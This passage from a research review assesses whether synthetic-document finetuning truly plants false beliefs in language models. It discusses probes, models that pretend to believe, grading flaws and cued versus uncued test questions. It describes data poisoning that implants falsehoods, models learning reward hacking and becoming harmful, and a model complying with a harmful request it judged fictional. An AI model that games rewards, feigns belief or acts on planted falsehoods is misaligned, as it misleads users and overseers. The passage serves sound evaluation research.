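The last row concerns different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. In the first row, which is the clearest case, the model seems to have been playing a role. It gave in on most of the character's false beliefs but defended 65% of the statements that were true both then and now, so it was not backing down whenever someone objected. In the other rows, the readings and the behaviour both changed, which is better evidence of a change in what the model takes to be true than either would be alone. However, Sturgeon and colleagues grant that their probes might track how plausible a statement sounds, and even after the shifts,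 most of these falsehoods score well below the average true statement.

It is not yet clear why prompted characters barely moved the readings in this study when conversations reversed them in the other. The studies used different models and topics. One also took its readings at the end of a statement, while the other took them at the word "yes" or "no". A reading taken at the answer may partly reflect whether that answer suits the conversation. Researchers could test this by taking both readings in the same conversation.

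An experimenter should specify whose belief the probe is supposed to read. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the ordinary assistant's, and counted something as its belief only if it gave the same answer in five separate runs with no reason to lie. By that standard, a probe fails if its reading matches the views of a flat-earther the model is playing, but the same probe works for someone who wants to predict the character's next sentence.

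## A worked audit: does a model believe a fact planted in training?

A planted fact is a false statement that researchers train into a model to study whether the model comes to believe it. The researchers know exactly which training texts introduced the claim, and they can ask the same questions of a copy that wasn't trained on them. If the trained copy recommends baking cakes at 450°F and the other copy recommends 350°F, the texts caused the difference.

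But the texts may have taught the model only what to say. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that researchers can't assume a model believes a planted fact, and that they need to check this as they would for any other belief.

### How researchers plant a fact

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. One language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that treat the false statement as true. Another model then trains on them by predicting each next word, as it did with web pages in its original training. Wang and colleagues tested the trained models with probes, open-ended questions, and multiple-choice questions with and without the true answer among the options. They concluded that the method worked for all but the most implausible claims.

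Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested the method more thoroughly, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. For each planted fact, they started with a description of a world in which it was true. In one world, a Dr Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios such as 61.8%, and a Swiss hedge fund used this to improve its predictions by 23%. A language model expanded each description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

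Each document began with a special tag, which made the trained model less likely to bring up the planted fact in unrelated conversations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used the same method but left out the tag, because training with it partly suppresses the fact in prompts that lack the tag. The tag is therefore a cue, but since ordinary questions don't contain it, it would make Slocum and colleagues' results look weaker.

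They planted 24 facts of four kinds:

| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | A revolt against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 |
| Event before the data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
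| Contradiction of basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

### What the trained models did

Slocum and colleagues compared each trained model with the original, with a model that received the false claim in its prompt, and with a model whose stored associations they had edited directly. Editing mostly failed, but the trained and prompted models both used the planted facts in distantly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

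When the researchers told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted model often returned to the true answer, while the trained one hardly changed. Extra reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, changed its position in at most 10% of its chains of thought.

Facts that contradict basic knowledge were much less stable. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A claim's plausibility to the original model, before any planting, predicted fairly well how successfully it could be planted. The probability the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

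### A model that was only pretending

A model can pass many of these tests by pretending to believe the planted claim. The blog post *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* repeated part of Wang and colleagues' work with a false claim about honey spoiling. A model trained on 10,000 documents scored between 48% and 78% on Wang and colleagues' four main measures. A model without this training that was told to pretend the claim was true scored 100% on all four, and stayed at or near 100% when the prompt also invited doubt.

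A test that believers and pretenders pass equally often provides no evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues therefore told their own models to pretend. These models did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise their reasoning, unlike the model in the blog post. The two studies used different facts and wording, so it isn't clear how reliably such scrutiny identifies a pretender.

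Slocum and colleagues also wrote questions on which a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle falsehoods and for events before the end of the training data, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the trained model. This difference is better evidence against pretence, because developers train models to avoid harm. It isn't conclusive, since the blog post describes DeepSeek's R1 model complying with a harmful request while noting in its reasoning that the setting was fictional.

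In a further experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the claim was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. By contrast, labelling the training documents as false weakened only the planted facts that contradict basic knowledge. So the ordinary trained model had learned something that it kept using without an instruction, even when the documents carried a warning.

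### When the old association survives

Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that a model can pass tests like these and still be influenced by an older association, which further training reveals. They studied reward hacking, exploiting a flaw in a training task to get the reward without doing the task. Models that learn to do this on coding problems often become deceptive or harmful in other settings. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents they had written, which presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws.

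The model then endorsed this view in direct questions, related tasks and debates. But when it learned to hack, it became more harmful than models that had learned to hack without reading the documents. The four training runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misconduct on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five without them (p = .008, the lowest value possible with nine runs). Putting a similar message in the prompt while the model learned to hack did prevent the harm.

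Planted documents could influence later training when they created a new association. Another set of documents associated reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, and a model trained on them gave more consequence-based answers after it learned to reward hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that adding an association is easier than overriding one from the original training, which would fit the trouble with inverse-cube gravity.

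This is a serious warning about the belief tests, but only an indirect criticism of Slocum and colleagues. Whether reward hacking is acceptable is partly a question of values, and a model could accept the documents' view and still become harmful for other reasons. The experiment also used only one model and one set of coding tasks.

### Who wrote and scored the questions

Slocum and colleagues do not report who wrote the test questions or what the writers knew. Anyone who wrote them with a description of the imaginary world at hand could have included hints without noticing. The untouched model answered the same questions, which guards against hints strong enough to work on their own, but not against hints that work only on a model trained on the documents.

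Claude 4 Sonnet scored the answers. Its instructions contained the question, the answer and both versions of the facts, but not the tested model's name or how it had been trained. Instructions are published for four kinds of question, and two of those sets also identified the false version. Withholding that would have helped little, because Claude can already identify the correct oven temperature for a cake. That ability matters mainly when it scores vague answers.

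The rules for vague answers matter more. In the estimation tasks, Claude had to mark an answer as ambiguous if it mentioned neither version's details, and the researchers excluded those answers. In the questions about indirect consequences, such answers usually counted as agreement with the truth. Suppose 30 of 100 answers mention the planted details, 10 mention the true ones and 60 mention neither. The planted-belief rate is 75% (30/40) under the first rule and 30% under the second. Differences between trained and untouched models should appear under either rule, but a single percentage means little without the number of excluded answers.

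The researchers also developed their method on Llama 3.3 70B, which then showed the strongest effects. Some other models scored about 20% lower on two measures. This choice of model probably makes the main results look a little better than they should, although planting facts worked on every model family they tried.

### What the prompts mention

The direct questions have to name the planted topic. One asks whether the Kansas amendment passed or failed, which offers both answers evenly. The distant tasks are supposed to avoid the planted fact, but some come close to stating it. A task about improving a trading program mentions that traders "seem to cluster orders around certain percentage-based retracement levels", which is most of the Fibonacci claim. A question about finance degrees asks what has driven demand "since 2018", the year of Dr Marconi's imaginary discovery.

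The comparison models show that the first hint has an effect. The directly edited model also proposed Fibonacci levels for the trading program, although Slocum and colleagues present its answer as not using the planted fact. Claude was instructed to disregard anything a model could infer from the task, which reduces the problem. But the hints could still prompt a trained model to recall its documents, so these tasks provide weaker evidence than they seem to that the model uses the fact unprompted.

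Two other checks make it unlikely that the model's answers depend on a narrow verbal trigger. Translating the direct questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean did not change the results, and neither did surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses.

### How the challengers argued

The trained and prompted models received the same fixed instruction to answer from common sense. In the debates, Claude knew which claim to attack and wrote its challenges during the four turns. This setup could produce an evaluator-in-the-loop effect, but Claude was arguing against the planted fact, so its challenges should have made the trained model look less convinced.

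The comparison with the prompted model is less secure, because the two models could face different arguments. In the published debates about Kansas, Claude told the trained model that a 52–48 result was too narrow to have such immediate effects, but never said that voters had rejected the amendment. It told the prompted model that the true outcome might have been different. Only the prompted model eventually backed down. One pair of debates can't show how often this happened, but a fixed script would ensure that both models faced the same arguments.

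Slocum and colleagues do not report a debate in which Claude attacks a true belief of the untouched model, which would show how firmly the model defends ordinary knowledge. They did make a similar comparison using simulated web search results. For most kinds of fact, a false account moved the untouched model about as far as a true account moved the trained one, so planted facts gave way to apparent evidence about as easily as real knowledge did.

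### Whether repeating the documents is enough

The most important weakness is that a model could pass many of the distant tasks by repeating its training documents. The trained model cited Dr Marconi, the Swiss hedge fund and the 23% improvement when asked whether finance students should study psychology. Claude's grading instructions treated specific details from the imaginary world as clear evidence of belief, which encouraged high marks for such answers.

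When estimating tuition revenue, the trained model listed the planted Fibonacci claim among the reasons for demand, then multiplied 14 programmes by 68 students and a tuition fee, and added research income. Nothing in the published calculation connects these numbers to the claim. The answer shows that the model recalled the claim in a new setting, but not that it reasoned from it.

Training on varied documents improved performance on distant tasks much more than training on paraphrases of one description. Slocum and colleagues take this as a sign that variety integrates the fact into the model's wider knowledge. The improvement may also have occurred because some documents covered the same subjects as the tests. The researchers do not report searching the documents for those subjects, or retraining without the matching documents, which would help to separate these explanations.

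### What the probes were tested against

Slocum and colleagues trained the standard probe on 200 multiple-choice answers about ordinary facts and checked that it worked on other simple statements. It then mostly classified the planted answers as true and the original ones as false, except for the least plausible facts. But it did the same for the prompted model, which by their account did not believe the claims. Telling the models to doubt themselves lowered the probe's readings more for the prompted model than for the trained one, which recovers some of the difference between them.

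By contrast, when Sturgeon and colleagues prompted the same model to play characters, its truth readings barely changed. Slocum and colleagues took their probe readings at the letter of the chosen answer, so the probe may have partly detected which answer the prompt called for.

A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers planted 20 false statements and 20 true ones, added 20 untouched topics, and repeatedly trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the remaining one. Planting true statements was a good control, because a probe that only recognised synthetic documents would misclassify them. The probe detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all five false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before.

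We learn little from the later events, because the model had no earlier knowledge that contradicted them. (The published list of falsehoods includes the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, which really happened, so the list may give the wrong version of them.) The three earlier events are more interesting, although a probe can miss a real difference.

Detection does not prove disbelief either. Part of the probe responded to whether something sounded normal, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than web pages do, a possible cue that Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. They did not vary the truth independently of a distractor such as Alice's opinion, or push the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model's advice changed, so the probes add much less to the case for belief than the answers do.

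Unrelated beliefs need checking too. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes and found that planting a fact in a 3-billion-parameter model also shifted control beliefs that should have stayed the same. Control beliefs were more stable in an 8-billion-parameter model, but related beliefs did not always update.

### One question with and without the cue

Suppose that researchers have planted the claim that professional bakers preheat ovens to 450°F for cakes. A cued question would be:

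"What oven temperature do professional bakers recommend for cakes, 350°F or 450°F?"

It repeats the planted sentence almost word for word and supplies the number. A model could complete the sentence from memory. An uncued version makes the model use the temperature to work out something else:

"My oven starts at 70°F and warms by 10°F a minute. The batter for a plain sponge will be ready at 8:00. When should I switch the oven on?"

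The oven takes 28 minutes to reach 350°F and 38 to reach 450°F, so the answers are 7:32 and 7:22. The researchers should first search the training documents for similar problems. They should also ask about meringues, which bake at about 200°F, a temperature the oven reaches in only 13 minutes.

| Model | Sponge | Meringues |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 7:32 | 7:47 |
| Uses the planted fact for cakes | 7:22 | 7:47 |
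| Says 450°F whenever an oven comes up | 7:22 | 7:22 |

A program can score the times without judging whether the answer sounds like belief. Several such problems, with different starting temperatures and heating rates, would make a lucky answer unlikely. A model told to pretend would give the same times as one that believed the fact, so the harm questions are still needed.

### The strongest claim the study supports

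Slocum and colleagues conclude that synthetic documents often plant beliefs that behave like genuine knowledge, but their evidence supports a somewhat narrower claim. After training on tens of thousands of documents that treat a plausible falsehood as true, Llama 3.3 70B asserts it without being told to, uses it in related tasks, and usually maintains it when told to doubt itself. Neither a hint in the questions nor simple pretence explains this pattern well. The pattern is good evidence that training lastingly changed what the model treats as true when it answers, but weaker evidence that the model draws new conclusions from the planted fact. For claims that contradict basic knowledge, even the change in the model's answers often depends on how someone asks.
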